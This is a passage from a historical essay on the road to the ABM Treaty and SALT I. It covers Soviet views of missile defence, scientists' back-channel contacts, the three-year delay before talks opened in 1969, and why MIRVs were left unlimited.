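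Garrity and Mahan, in *Nixon and Arms Control*, show that Nixon and Kissinger regarded Safeguard as their main leverage for obtaining limits on Soviet missiles, and that Nixon pressed senators in 1971 not to cut it while he was negotiating. According to the U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*, Kenneth Rush, the deputy defense secretary, called it a "catalyst" for the agreements in 1972 and recalled that the Russians had been more concerned about defences than the Americans were. Rush had an interest in saying so, but Soviet planners could still worry about a system that American engineers thought feeble, because they had to allow for what it might become by the time their next missiles were ready.

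Safeguard's opponents also helped bring about an agreement. If a secure majority had supported the system, Nixon would have had less reason to trade it away, and the officials who wanted to defend cities would have been in a stronger position. The argument may have delayed negotiations somewhat, because Nixon spent the spring and summer of 1969 reviewing strategic programmes and lobbying senators. The talks opened in November, a little over three months after the Senate votes.

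## How Moscow came to accept limits on missile defence, 1964–1972

When Alexei Kosygin visited London in February 1967, the British foreign secretary, George Brown, asked him whether the superpowers could agree to stop building missile defences "before things went too far". Kosygin found the question odd. He thought Johnson and McNamara were asking why anyone should make defensive missiles when offensive ones were cheaper, and he asked what sort of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". If all countries could perfect their defences, he said, mankind could live in peace.

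The words come from the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), notes that an American official copied from the British record, so they are at best a close paraphrase. Kosygin is less high-minded elsewhere in the notes. He fully understood that one country's defences led the other to build more offensive weapons. He did not want to develop missile defences, because they were very costly, but the position was "very complex". He also said that his government had not made a final decision, although it had been building a defence around Moscow for two or three years. His practical objection was that if both countries gave up their defences, the money saved would go into offensive missiles.

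At a press conference on 9 February 1967, Kosygin said that defensive systems could not be considered a cause of arms races. Six days later *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, wrote that he had declared his government ready to discuss averting a new race in both offensive and defensive weapons. Anderson (1967), reporting from Moscow in *Russians Agree to Missile Talks*, described this as the first hint that the Soviet government would negotiate. On 2 March Johnson announced that Kosygin had written to agree to talks.

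Major General Nikolai Talensky had made Kosygin's moral case more carefully in a Soviet journal in October 1964. He argued that a state relying on deterrence alone depends on its enemy's goodwill and intentions, which no prudent government should want. General Wheeler's case for defending American cities rested on much the same worry. Talensky's argument had an obvious appeal in the Soviet Union, which had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War.

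### The defences around Moscow

In March 1961, Soviet engineers at a test range in Kazakhstan destroyed a ballistic missile's warhead in flight for the first time. Official claims changed at about the same time, according to the year-by-year list in the CIA's *Soviet Statements on Strategic Defensive Missile Systems* (1967). In 1960 both Khrushchev and his defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, said that nothing could stop a ballistic missile. In October 1961 Malinovsky told a party congress that the problem was solved, and the following July Khrushchev boasted of interceptors that could hit a fly in space. But hitting one target on a test range is much easier than defending a city against an attacker who chooses the time, the direction and the number of missiles.

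The Soviet Union paraded its first supposed interceptor, which NATO called Griffon, through Moscow in November 1963. American analysts thought it was only an improved anti-aircraft missile. When the US Army attaché raised this in January 1967 with Major General Chernyshev, an aide to the chief of the Soviet General Staff, Chernyshev replied that "sometimes it pays to be cunning". The real interceptor, Galosh, appeared in a parade in November 1964, inside a large tube. The *NAC ABM Briefing* that Cleveland gave the NATO allies in 1967 described Galosh as roughly comparable to the American Spartan but less advanced. It added that a second system, which the Soviet Union was deploying at several places, was probably meant to counter aircraft.

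Like Spartan, Galosh carried a nuclear warhead and was designed to meet its target far above the ground, so decoys were a problem for it too. Marshal Nikolai Krylov, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, had written in *Izvestia* in November 1963 that no defence could ward off a missile attack, partly because it was difficult to tell a real warhead from a dummy. A year later he wrote in *Pravda* that Soviet scientists had solved the problem of intercepting missiles, apparently meaning foreign missiles but not Soviet ones.

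Soviet claims then became more modest. In April 1966 Malinovsky told another party congress that his forces could reliably destroy any aircraft and "many" enemy missiles, rather than "any" missiles, as he had said earlier. Other officers took up the new wording. In private that November, Marshal Matvei Zakharov, the chief of the General Staff, told the American attaché that attackers could overcome a missile defence to some extent, as they could any defence. Since each country could destroy the other, he said, neither could seriously consider attacking. General Pavel Batov, a former deputy defence minister, said in January 1967 that no system gave complete protection, but that this one would make the enemy's task harder and ensure that some Soviet missiles survived to retaliate. He also said the high command unanimously considered it essential.

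The Soviet Union eventually finished four complexes around Moscow, about half the number originally planned. If crews fired two interceptors at each approaching object, their 64 launchers could have engaged 32 warheads or decoys before reloading.

### What the scientists said, and to whom

Scientists from both alliances had been meeting privately since 1957, when the first Pugwash conference was held in Nova Scotia. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, treat the conferences as a political actor in their own right. The Soviet participants travelled with their government's permission, which limited what they could say but also meant they had officials to report to when they got home.

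In January 1964, two Americans presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. They were Jack Ruina, who had recently run the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, and Murray Gell-Mann, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology. According to von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics*, American scientists told their Soviet colleagues that year that missile defences would fail against a determined adversary, that deploying them would stimulate a race between offence and defence, and that the two countries should therefore sign a treaty to limit them.

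The American government made Moscow a similar proposal in the same month. Nazarkin (2021), in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, quotes Dobrynin's memoirs on a lunch with William Foster of ACDA on 16 January. Foster argued that both countries could renounce large missile defences, which he expected to cost at least $15 to $20 billion. Nazarkin notes that the Soviet Union had already begun to build its system by then. Batov's account suggests that the high command had recommended it not long before, in 1963 or 1964. Both American approaches therefore reached Moscow just after it had committed itself to missile defence.

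The next contact went no better. Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, had organised a small group of Americans to meet regularly with Soviet scientists, and the two sides first met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1964. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control*, the Ford Foundation paid for the project and Mikhail Millionshchikov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, secured his academy's cooperation. The Soviet delegates told the Americans that their government was firmly committed to missile defence and that "the defense can catch up with the offense", as the CIA recorded.

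Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, appealed directly to the leadership, also without success. In 1961, when Khrushchev told a gathering of scientists to prepare for new nuclear tests, Sakharov passed him a note warning of a new arms race, especially in long-range missiles and missile defence. By Sakharov's account in The New York Review of Books, Khrushchev put the note in his pocket and told the guests at dinner that Sakharov was a good scientist who should leave foreign policy to the specialists.

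In July 1967 Sakharov sent the party's Central Committee a memorandum on the moratorium on missile defence that Johnson had proposed. His widow, Bonner, writes in *Sakharov's Advice on ABM Defense* (1999) that he thought a moratorium would benefit the Soviet Union as much as the United States. He suggested an exception for small defences against one or several missiles fired by an outlaw regime. He also wanted a public discussion, which the Central Committee refused. His essay on progress and intellectual freedom, which again called for a moratorium, filled three pages of the *New York Times* on 22 July 1968, according to the Sakharov Foundation's *Fifty-seven years ago* (2025). Nearly four weeks earlier, Gromyko had announced that Moscow was ready to talk. Officials may have seen the manuscript before then, but Bonner knew of no evidence that it had influenced them.

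### The Moscow meeting of December 1967

The Doty group's best-documented exchange on missile defence took place in Moscow from 28 to 30 December 1967, three months after McNamara announced the Sentinel system. When Millionshchikov agreed to the meeting, an official at the National Security Council (1967) called his agreement "at least, a sign of interest" but wondered whether the Soviets were only seeking information before official talks. On 5 December the Americans met government officials in Washington, including Morton Halperin, who had written *Strategy and Arms Control* with Schelling and now worked at the Pentagon. The National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967) records that most of the group thought the most useful thing they could do was bring the Soviet government to official talks.

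The Soviets hardly saw the American participants as private citizens. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists Jerome Wiesner, who had been Kennedy's science adviser, and two other men who had served on the president's science advisory committee. Ruina and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, also attended.

The Soviet scientists proposed their own agenda. Its opening items included cutting nuclear forces to a "minimum umbrella", the small deterrent that Gromyko had suggested in 1962. They also included ways of reducing missile defences and "keeping them thin". Three and a half years earlier, Soviet delegates had told the same American group that defence could catch up.

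The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' record of the meeting, *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, does not suggest that the Americans were instructing the Russians. Doty admitted that the argument over missile defence had been inconclusive and that both governments seemed determined to have light systems. He said these would do no harm while they stayed light, but neither country could be sure that the other's would stay light. Ruina told the Soviet scientists that their government's statements had contributed to the American decision. Opponents of the system in Washington found it hard to argue against building one when the Soviet Union might do so.

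Alexander Shchukin, a Soviet radio engineer, asked whether missile defence had led the Americans to develop multiple warheads. George Rathjens, another of the Americans, said that it had, and that the new Poseidon missile and the multiple-warhead ICBMs were a response to Soviet defences, and perhaps an overreaction. Wiesner then said that defences mattered more as missile forces shrank. He had once imagined each side keeping an umbrella of 100 to 200 rockets, and he thought a defence would be extremely unsettling at that level.

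Vladimir Khvostov, a Soviet historian who remembered the Udaipur conference, was pleased to hear the Americans discuss offence and defence together, and said this was very different from what he had heard in 1964. Millionshchikov agreed that it was a definite advance. In their view, the Americans had changed their position. When the United States had several times as many missiles, a ban on defences alone had looked to Soviet scientists like a way of preserving the American lead.

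Two of the men present were soon directly involved in the negotiations. Kissinger became Nixon's national security adviser a year later, and Shchukin joined the Soviet delegation to SALT. Their roles show how the argument could have reached official policy, but not what Shchukin or Millionshchikov told the Politburo, or whether Brezhnev was interested.

### Why the policy changed

Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* argues that networks such as Pugwash changed Soviet policy on arms control. A review of the book in Physics Today says he makes a powerful case that such movements influenced both governments, whose officials tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs. Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) gives more weight to Washington. It argues that a community of American experts worked out the theory of arms control at home, the American government chose it as the basis for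 negotiation, and the idea then spread to the Soviet Union and into the ABM Treaty. Halperin, for example, wrote a book on the subject before taking a post at the Pentagon. Adler's argument does not depend much on whether academics or diplomats brought the idea to Moscow.

Soviet scientists themselves claimed some influence. In a draft memorandum of September 1972, included in slides published by the ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, Millionshchikov listed the ABM Treaty and SALT I among agreements that had grown out of Pugwash proposals. He was reporting to his academy on 15 years of work in which he had played a leading part, so he had reason to overstate its effect. *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, in Physics Today, reports that another group of Soviet scientists wrote to their American colleagues in 1983 that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet physicists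 in the late 1960s that missile defences were futile and counterproductive. This is good evidence that the American physicists persuaded their Soviet colleagues. Von Hippel goes further and credits Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, with helping to persuade their government.

Few documents cover that last step. Evangelista worked in the Soviet archives and found less than one might hope, according to Russian Peace and Democracy's notes of a conversation with him, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994). A greater difficulty is that Soviet leaders knew the main arguments years before they acted on them. Krylov understood decoys in 1963, and Dobrynin heard about the cost in January 1964. Kosygin told the British in February 1967 that he understood how defences stimulated offence, but he rejected their conclusion. Persuasion may still have mattered, because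 an argument that sounds self-serving from an American official may sound different from a Soviet academician, but something else had to make the argument convenient to believe.

The weakness of the Moscow system is one possible reason the Soviet Union accepted limits on missile defence. It would account for Malinovsky's retreat in 1966 and the smaller number of complexes. It explains the treaty less well, since a government that has lost faith in its interceptors can stop building them without one. Cost is an incomplete explanation for the same reason. Kosygin plainly disliked the expense, and the American intelligence agencies thought that economic pressure did much to bring Moscow to the talks. But Foster's estimate of the price in 1964 did not stop construction, and the Soviet Union could have saved the money without a treaty.

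A treaty gave Moscow a limit on the American system, which it could not get by stopping its own work unilaterally. In February 1967 Kosygin could still say that the United States was doing less work on missile defence than the Soviet Union. By autumn the United States had announced Sentinel, a defence for the whole country with better radars and a faster short-range interceptor, while the Soviet Union was still working on the defence of one city. British officials feared the decision would harden Soviet policy, and Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported speculation that Brezhnev and the military might now press for more arms against Kosygin's wishes. The American officials who briefed Doty's group that December had seen no sign that Sentinel had made talks harder to arrange, and Moscow agreed to talks six months later.

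Sentinel cannot fully explain why Moscow agreed to negotiate, because Kosygin had agreed in principle to talks before McNamara announced it. But by then Congress had voted money for the American system, and Johnson had publicly warned that Soviet defences might compel him to respond. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) adds that competition in defences could have worsened the ICBM race, and that the wish to avoid this gave Moscow a powerful motive to negotiate.

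Soviet behaviour once the talks had begun also suggests that the American programme was a reason Moscow accepted limits. In 1967 Kosygin objected that limiting defences alone would shift the money into missiles, yet by the end of 1970 his government was proposing such a limit. The Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in ICBMs and was still building them, so if the savings went into silos, most of the new silos would be Soviet. The American defence therefore probably mattered most to the leadership, and the Soviet system's own troubles made that system easier to give up. The scientists had meanwhile given the leadership a respectable reason to bargain away a system that Kosygin had defended as humane.

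### Vulnerable in practice

The ABM Treaty allowed only 100 interceptors around Moscow and left the rest of the Soviet population without a defence against missiles. Moscow was not much safer, because one American submarine with 16 Poseidon missiles, each carrying about ten warheads, could launch more warheads than the treaty allowed the city interceptors. American war plans had long called for massive attacks on Soviet missile defences at the start of a nuclear war, and Unredacted notes that they still did after 1972. The defence may therefore have drawn more warheads to the Moscow region than it could have stopped.

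Moscow's Galosh missile defence still had some use against smaller nuclear powers. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which Kissinger's office prepared for the Moscow summit, warned him to expect critics to say that the Soviet Union would get some protection against China, Britain and France. Britain was worried enough to spend heavily in the 1970s on a new front end for its Polaris missiles, with decoys to get past Galosh.

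Soviet military writers did not present limits on missile defence as desirable. Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, whose book *Military Strategy* was the standard Soviet text, called protecting the country from nuclear attack one of the key problems of strategy, and wrote in 1964 that missile defence would matter greatly in achieving a war's aims. Officers kept writing about how to fight and win a nuclear war for years after the ABM treaty. In September 1972 Marshal Andrei Grechko, the defence minister, assured Soviet legislators that the treaty did not limit research on defending the country against nuclear missiles.

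Some American critics later took such writing as proof that Moscow had never accepted mutual vulnerability. Moscow had certainly not accepted it as a principle. It kept its large air defences and civil defence programme, and it continued to build missiles that could threaten American silos, another way to limit the damage from retaliation. But Soviet military staffs, like their American counterparts, had to plan for wars that their governments hoped to avoid, and Zakharov had told the attaché in 1966 that neither country could prevent its own destruction.

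## Three years from invitation to first meeting, 1966–1969

While Soviet leaders were changing their minds about missile defence, the American government waited for them to name a date for talks. On 7 December 1966 Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador in Moscow whom Johnson trusted on Soviet affairs, proposed to Dobrynin that the two countries negotiate a freeze on both offensive and defensive weapons. Their delegations first met on 17 November 1969, almost three years later.

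### An agreement without a date

Johnson sent Thompson back to Moscow as ambassador and wrote to Kosygin on 21 January 1967, proposing discussions to "curb the strategic arms race". Kosygin replied on 27 February that his government was "prepared to continue the exchange of views" on strategic nuclear weapons, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the letters. Johnson announced this as an agreement to talk, although it did not commit Kosygin to a date, place or delegation and could have meant only further conversations between ambassadors.

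The American government was not ready for much more than conversation either. In January 1967 State Department officials proposed a ban on testing any new strategic weapon, which would have stopped the MIRV programme. The Joint Chiefs did not object to exploring limits with Moscow, according to their memorandum in the U.S. State Department's collection. But they insisted that a ban on MIRV tests would need inspectors in the Soviet Union, although there was evidence that satellites could verify compliance. Kieninger found that this dispute lasted until June 1968. If Kosygin had named a date in the spring of 1967, American officials would have had to settle the dispute quickly, as they did the following year.

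Kosygin came to the United Nations in June 1967, after the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Johnson met him at Glassboro on 23 and 25 June and complained that nothing had happened in the three months since Kosygin had agreed to talks. Over lunch McNamara urged limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin said he would agree if the Americans considered the whole arms race, offence and defence together, and McNamara answered that he had proposed exactly that.

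Two days later Johnson asked more than once when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin raised a new objection whenever the Americans answered one. He now objected that the American proposals dealt only with weapons. He offered to bring a delegation of experts to the United States if Johnson really wanted to discuss disarmament, but he saw little prospect of success while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

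The reason was probably that the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had not authorised Kosygin to bargain, as Dobrynin wrote in his memoirs, which Kieninger cites. American officials were unsure what Kosygin had agreed to. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* records the exchanges. Read seems to have compiled it because the National Security Council was still discussing the question in February 1968.

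### Vietnam or the unfinished build-up

Kosygin's explanation, the Vietnam War, was partly true. In February 1965 American aircraft bombed North Vietnam while he was visiting its capital, Hanoi. The State Department's *Summary* of Johnson's dealings with Moscow describes a near-freeze in relations for much of the next two years. Kosygin told the American ambassador, Foy Kohler, that progress was possible only if Johnson could "extract himself from Vietnam". American analysts thought that the Soviet Union was competing with China for the loyalty of militant Communist parties, which made friendly negotiations with Washington awkward.

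American diplomats in Moscow called the freeze "controlled" because the Soviet government still made agreements that it thought served its interests. In 1966 it signed a civil aviation agreement and negotiated most of the Outer Space Treaty. Kohler believed the Soviet government had pursued the space treaty despite the Vietnam War because it could not afford an arms race in space.

Kosygin agreed to missile talks in June 1968, while the Vietnam War was still going on. By then Johnson had stopped bombing most of North Vietnam and peace talks had begun in Paris, so the Soviet government could negotiate with less embarrassment than a year earlier.

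Kieninger gives the other explanation, that Soviet leaders wanted parity before they negotiated. A freeze would have given them equality in ICBMs by the summer of 1968, but not at the time of Glassboro in June 1967. Vietnam and the lack of parity both became smaller obstacles between those summers, so the dates alone don't show which one delayed the talks. The agreements of 1966 suggest that Moscow set Vietnam aside when it wanted a treaty, so the unfinished build-up probably mattered more. This is an inference, because Kosygin had good reason not to tell the Americans if he was waiting for more silos.

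Soviet leaders may also have been undecided. After Glassboro, Dobrynin told Kohler that Moscow had no fixed policy towards the United States and discussed everything case by case.

In June 1968 the Politburo was still trying to use negotiations as leverage over American policy on Vietnam. On 20 June it considered talks with the United States on peaceful nuclear explosions, the use of nuclear blasts for engineering work. It planned to use the talks to influence American policy, "first and foremost on Vietnam and the Middle East", according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Protocol No. 86* (1968). Kosygin sent Johnson his letter on the missile talks the next day.

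### Summer 1968

Johnson had tried again in January 1968 through Thompson. On 2 May he wrote to Kosygin, proposing that the two governments announce negotiations during the United Nations debate on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In his reply of 21 June, quoted in another State Department *Editorial Note*, Kosygin attached "great importance" to restraint in the arms race and hoped for a more concrete exchange of views before long. He wrote it three days before the Senate vote that supporters of missile defence credited with bringing Moscow to the talks.

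The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably affected the timing, since it obliged the superpowers to negotiate about their own weapons. The two leaders announced the talks on 1 July, the day the treaty opened for signature. In *Text of letter from Chairman of the USSR Council of Minister*, Kosygin (1968) proposed opening the talks in Geneva on 30 September, noting that this was immediately after a conference of non-nuclear states there. He also wanted to announce the date before the conference began.

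American officials now had a deadline, and on 14 August a committee representing the main agencies approved a negotiating proposal. Its most delicate point was what to do about MIRVs. The intelligence agencies had advised in July that the United States could detect MIRV flight tests, but not those on missiles already in silos. According to Kieninger, Johnson and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, seemed willing to support a ban but thought that proposing it openly would turn the military against the talks. Clark Clifford, who had replaced McNamara, opposed a ban.

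The solution was an American position that neither banned MIRVs nor explicitly allowed them. The Joint Chiefs accepted it after the first MIRV test on 16 August. If the Soviets proposed halting MIRV testing or deployment, the delegation was to refer the proposal to Washington.

Johnson also wanted to meet Kosygin in person. In late July Clifford advised him not to hurry, warning that Soviet troops might intervene in Czechoslovakia, where Alexander Dubček's Communist government had relaxed its control of the press and public life. Johnson went ahead. On 19 August Dobrynin gave Rusk a handwritten note inviting the president to the Soviet Union in the first ten days of October. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, reported the invitation that day in *Telegram From the President’s Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*. The White House planned to announce the visit at ten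 o'clock on the morning of 21 August.

### The night before the announcement

At 8.15 on the evening of 20 August Dobrynin came to the White House and read out a message saying that the Czechoslovak government had asked for military help and that Soviet and allied troops were going in. The State Department's *Summary of Meeting* (1968) shows that Johnson was slow to react. He said he had missed a word or two, asked Rostow to sum up the message, and promised to study it in the morning. He then went back to planning a breakfast for the people he wanted to brief before the announcement.

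Later that night Johnson called an emergency meeting of the National Security Council. The State Department's *Notes of Emergency Meeting of the National Security Council* record Rusk's view that the timing showed Soviet contempt for the United States. Clifford said they would have to delay the announcement. Johnson asked whether attending a summit would look like condoning the invasion, and he told Rusk to let Dobrynin know there would be no announcement the next day.

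Soviet records suggest that Soviet leaders were not acting out of contempt. *Decisions of the Politburo of the Central Committee of the CPSU* (1968), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, shows that on 18 August the Politburo confirmed Kosygin's letter on the missile talks. Two days before the invasion, it also sent senior party officials a justification for using troops, according to *Prague Spring*. Soviet leaders were arranging missile talks and an invasion at the same time. They told Johnson that events in Czechoslovakia should not harm relations with the United States, and they may have expected him to agree.

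Williams (1998), in *Nové zdroje o sovietskom rozhodovacom procese v priebehu československej krízy 1968*, argues that a fairly united Politburo decided to invade Czechoslovakia because its members believed that Dubček and his colleagues were deceiving them. He rejects the older Western view that the invasion resulted from a factional struggle in Moscow. If he is right, nobody in the Soviet leadership intended the damage that the invasion did to the talks.

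### Johnson's attempts to revive the summit

Both governments returned to the subject within weeks. On 5 September the Politburo instructed Gromyko to put a Soviet memorandum on halting the arms race before the UN General Assembly, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Extract, Protocol No. 99* (1968). The same day Johnson met Thompson, who was about to sound out Dobrynin. On 16 September Rostow handed Dobrynin an American memorandum, which is included in the State Department's *Strategic Arms Control and the Abortive Summit July-December 1968*. The Soviet government was willing to hold a summit on missiles, Vietnam and the Middle East.

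Some of the doubts came from Johnson's own officials. Charles Bohlen, a senior State Department expert on the Soviet Union, told Rusk that many people would take a summit as acceptance of the invasion and that it would hinder American efforts to strengthen NATO. Rostow thought the Soviet government should first set a date for withdrawing its troops.

After Nixon won the election in November, Rostow reported that Moscow was "clearly ready to go". Rusk and Clifford advised Johnson to go ahead, and Clifford warned that a Nixon team might need a year to prepare. The Americans suggested meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 December.

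Nixon had already told the Soviet leadership that he would not be bound by any agreement Johnson made, and that he "seriously objected" to a summit. Thompson raised the Geneva meeting with Gromyko but got no firm answer. Soviet leaders had little reason to make concessions to a president who would leave office in a few weeks, and by 11 December the White House had lost interest too. A week later Kissinger told a Soviet embassy official that a summit before the inauguration could only be propaganda to embarrass the new administration. He added that Nixon was very interested in serious talks on missiles.

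### Nixon's review and Moscow's silence

Nixon took office on 20 January 1969 and did not accept the position the agencies had agreed the previous August, so his officials started again. The main difficulties, according to the State Department's *Preface* to its documents on the talks, were the Soviet SS-9, the dispute over MIRVs, and the possible conflict between an agreement and Nixon's missile defence. The National Security Council first formally discussed negotiating positions in late June, according to Time's *Week of June 27, 1969*. In July the administration set up a Verification Panel to study how well the United States could monitor Soviet compliance.

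Nixon also wanted something in return for negotiating. Under his policy of linkage, he tied progress with Moscow on one subject to Soviet behaviour on others. The State Department's volume on relations with the Soviet Union in these years lists a Middle East settlement and Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War among his aims. Kosygin had put off missile talks in 1967 because of American actions in Vietnam, and in 1969 Nixon was in no hurry to begin them, partly because he hoped Moscow would help him get out of the war.

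Linkage could work only if the Soviet Union wanted the talks more than the United States did, and Soviet leaders were careful not to give that impression. In early May 1969 Dobrynin dined with Thompson, who had left his post in Moscow that January. According to the State Department's record, Dobrynin said his government was disturbed by American press reports claiming that economic pressure made it eager to begin the talks. More than a month earlier, his government had instructed him not to raise the subject. He also asked Thompson whether the Nixon administration would accept parity or insist on superiority.

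In June the United States told the Soviet Union that it was ready to start that summer, although Moscow had made no concession on Vietnam to justify the American delay. The Soviet government did not agree to a date until October. Dobrynin's remarks suggest that it did not want to look anxious. It could also expect the Senate's August votes on Safeguard to show how much missile defence the Americans were likely to build, and it was preoccupied with armed clashes on the Chinese border. These explanations are only plausible guesses. The Soviet delay also allowed the Soviet Union to finish more silos.

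The delay probably did the Americans little harm. The State Department's *SALT I, 1969–1972* dates their preparations from 27 January to 12 November 1969, five days before the first meeting. If a delegation had gone to Helsinki in July, it would have left before Nixon's officials had decided what it should ask for.

### Counting the months

The table breaks down the 35 months from Thompson's approach to the first meeting. The figures are approximate, and rounding adds a few days to the total.

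| Period | Months | What was holding up the talks |
|---|---|---|
| December 1966 – February 1967 | 2.5 | Exchange of letters between Johnson and Kosygin |
| February 1967 – June 1968 | 16 | Moscow named no date, because of its unfinished build-up, Vietnam and perhaps indecision |
| June – August 1968 | 2 | Both governments were preparing |
| August 1968 – January 1969 | 5 | The invasion of Czechoslovakia, then the American election and Nixon's objections |
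| January – June 1969 | 5 | Nixon's review and linkage |
| June – October 1969 | 4 | Moscow did not answer |
| October – November 1969 | 1 | Arrangements for the meeting |

This count overstates the Soviet Union's share of the blame, since it puts 20 months, more than half of the total, down to the Soviet failure to name a date. An earlier Soviet answer would not have saved the whole period, because American agencies were arguing about MIRVs for most of the first 16 months and were still writing their position during the last four.

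The delay caused by the invasion of Czechoslovakia is also hard to measure. The talks opened thirteen and a half months after 30 September 1968, the date Kosygin had proposed. But if they had begun on time, Johnson would have had less than four months to conduct them, and Nixon would very likely have suspended them for a review. The invasion certainly prevented a summit and one autumn of negotiation. Nixon's review and Moscow's slow reply caused most of the remaining ten months of delay.

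### Garthoff's lost ban

Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official who had helped draft the January 1967 proposal for a ban on testing new weapons, later argued that Johnson and Rusk had been prepared that autumn to propose a complete ban on both MIRVs and missile defences, but that the invasion prevented them.

Some of the evidence supports him. Johnson and Rusk agreed that serious limits would require a ban on MIRVs, and their instructions to the delegation left room for one. A ban would also have been easier to check then than at any later time, because neither country had tested MIRVs enough to rely on them. The United States had carried out its first test only that August. By June 1969 it had tested MIRVs on the Minuteman missile seven times and had scheduled 21 more tests for the following year.

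But unless the Soviet delegation raised the subject first, Johnson would have had to break his understanding with the Joint Chiefs, who wanted the weapon and insisted on inspections. A total ban on missile defence would have been harder still, because Johnson would have had to cancel Sentinel a year after announcing it and the Soviet Union would have had to dismantle the defences around Moscow.

Any treaty would also have needed two-thirds of the Senate, and probably Nixon's support, because there was hardly time to negotiate and ratify one before he took office. Nixon wanted MIRVs. In April 1969 Senator Edward Brooke, a Massachusetts Republican, urged him to propose a moratorium on testing them, and Kissinger advised Nixon that it would limit his options. Ending a moratorium that Johnson had agreed with Moscow would have been harder than refusing to start one, especially since 45 members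 of Congress were warning against MIRVs by June 1969. Talks in autumn 1968 could therefore plausibly have produced at most a pause in testing, and Nixon would have had to decide whether to continue it.

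## Why multiple warheads were left out, 1965–1972

When Nixon became president in January 1969, the United States had been testing MIRVs for five months. Three years later he signed an agreement that capped launchers but let each country put as many warheads on a missile as the missile could carry. Several of his officials had warned him in 1969 that such an agreement would move the competition from launchers to warheads.

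### How MIRVs favour the attacker

Missiles with one warhead each are poor weapons for attacking silos, because the attacker usually uses up more missiles than it destroys. Suppose two countries have 1,000 such missiles each, and a warhead aimed at a silo has a 70 per cent chance of destroying it. If one country fires all its missiles at the other's silos, it destroys about 700 missiles and has none left, while the other country still has about 300.

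An attacker who wants to do better must aim two warheads at each silo. A silo then survives only if both warheads fail, so the chance of destroying it is

1 − (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.91.

Attacking 1,000 silos in this way takes 2,000 warheads. The number of missiles depends on how many warheads each one carries.

| Warheads per missile | Missiles fired | Silos destroyed | Silos destroyed per missile fired |
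|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 910 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 667 | 910 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 250 | 910 | 3.6 |

A country with 1,000 single-warhead missiles cannot carry out this attack. With eight warheads on each missile, it can fire 250 missiles and keep 750, leaving the victim with 90. The attack is even more tempting if the victim's missiles also carry eight warheads, because two warheads will then probably destroy eight. McGeorge Bundy, whom Kieninger quotes, later called MIRVed missiles in silos a "good killer, but not a good survivor". MIRVs would thus bring back Schelling and Halperin's fear of surprise attack.

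Comparing the number of warheads with the number of silos overstates the attacker's advantage, because the first explosion over a silo may destroy the second warhead on its way in, and the victim may launch its missiles before the attack arrives. Submarines at sea would survive even a successful attack on the silos. MIRVs therefore threatened silos much more than they threatened assured retaliation, and officials who cared mainly about retaliation worried about them less.

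American silos were at greater risk in the long run, because the Soviet SS-9 was so large. According to *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a State Department memorandum by Spiers (1970), it could lift about seven times as much as Minuteman. In 1969 ACDA forecast that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each SS-9. A force of 400 SS-9s would then carry 3,200 warheads, more than three for each of 1,000 Minuteman silos. If each warhead had a 70 per cent chance of destroying its target, only about 23 silos would survive.

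### Two reasons for wanting them

Johnson approved the American programme in January 1965 and announced it to Congress that month without using the term MIRV. His administration justified it as a hedge against Soviet missile defences and a cheap way to add firepower. Kieninger writes that McNamara opposed the programme, but McNamara funded it in his budgets and relied on it when he declined to build more silos. In January 1968 he told Johnson that accurate MIRVs on the SS-9 could destroy Minuteman missiles in the ground. The first American test was on 16 August, and the invasion of Czechoslovakia then ended whatever chance Johnson had of negotiating a ban.

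The justification mattered because a treaty banning missile defence would make MIRVs unnecessary if the United States needed them only to get past Soviet interceptors. If it wanted them to hit more targets, it would still want them under such a treaty.

According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, Nixon asked in June 1969 whether MIRVs were important because they allowed the United States to hit additional targets, and General Wheeler agreed that they did. Wheeler also opposed even a year's pause in testing because it would confine American missiles to single warheads. The military therefore had a reason to keep MIRVs whatever happened to the defences around Moscow.

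The minutes also show uncertainty about who was ahead. The Soviet Union had been testing the SS-9 with three warheads, but it was unclear whether it could aim each one separately. Laird thought the Soviets might have moved ahead of the United States if all their tests had succeeded. In that case a ban on further tests would have left the Soviet Union with a finished weapon.

The CIA's analysts were more doubtful. Ray Locker, who wrote a book about Nixon's foreign policy, says in Time that there was no proof of Soviet MIRV tests on the giant missiles and that Kissinger knew the agency was right. He says the agency's director, Richard Helms, gave in to White House pressure to change its estimate. The analysts' caution turned out to be justified, as Kieninger dates the first Soviet MIRV tests to the summer of 1973.

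### "Stop Where We Are"

Gerard Smith, the head of ACDA, sent the secretary of state, William Rogers, a plan called "Stop Where We Are" on 9 May 1969. Under it, both countries would freeze their strategic forces, including bombers and missile defences, and would not introduce MIRVs, mobile ICBMs or new re-entry vehicles. They could continue laboratory research and fire existing missiles to check that they still worked.

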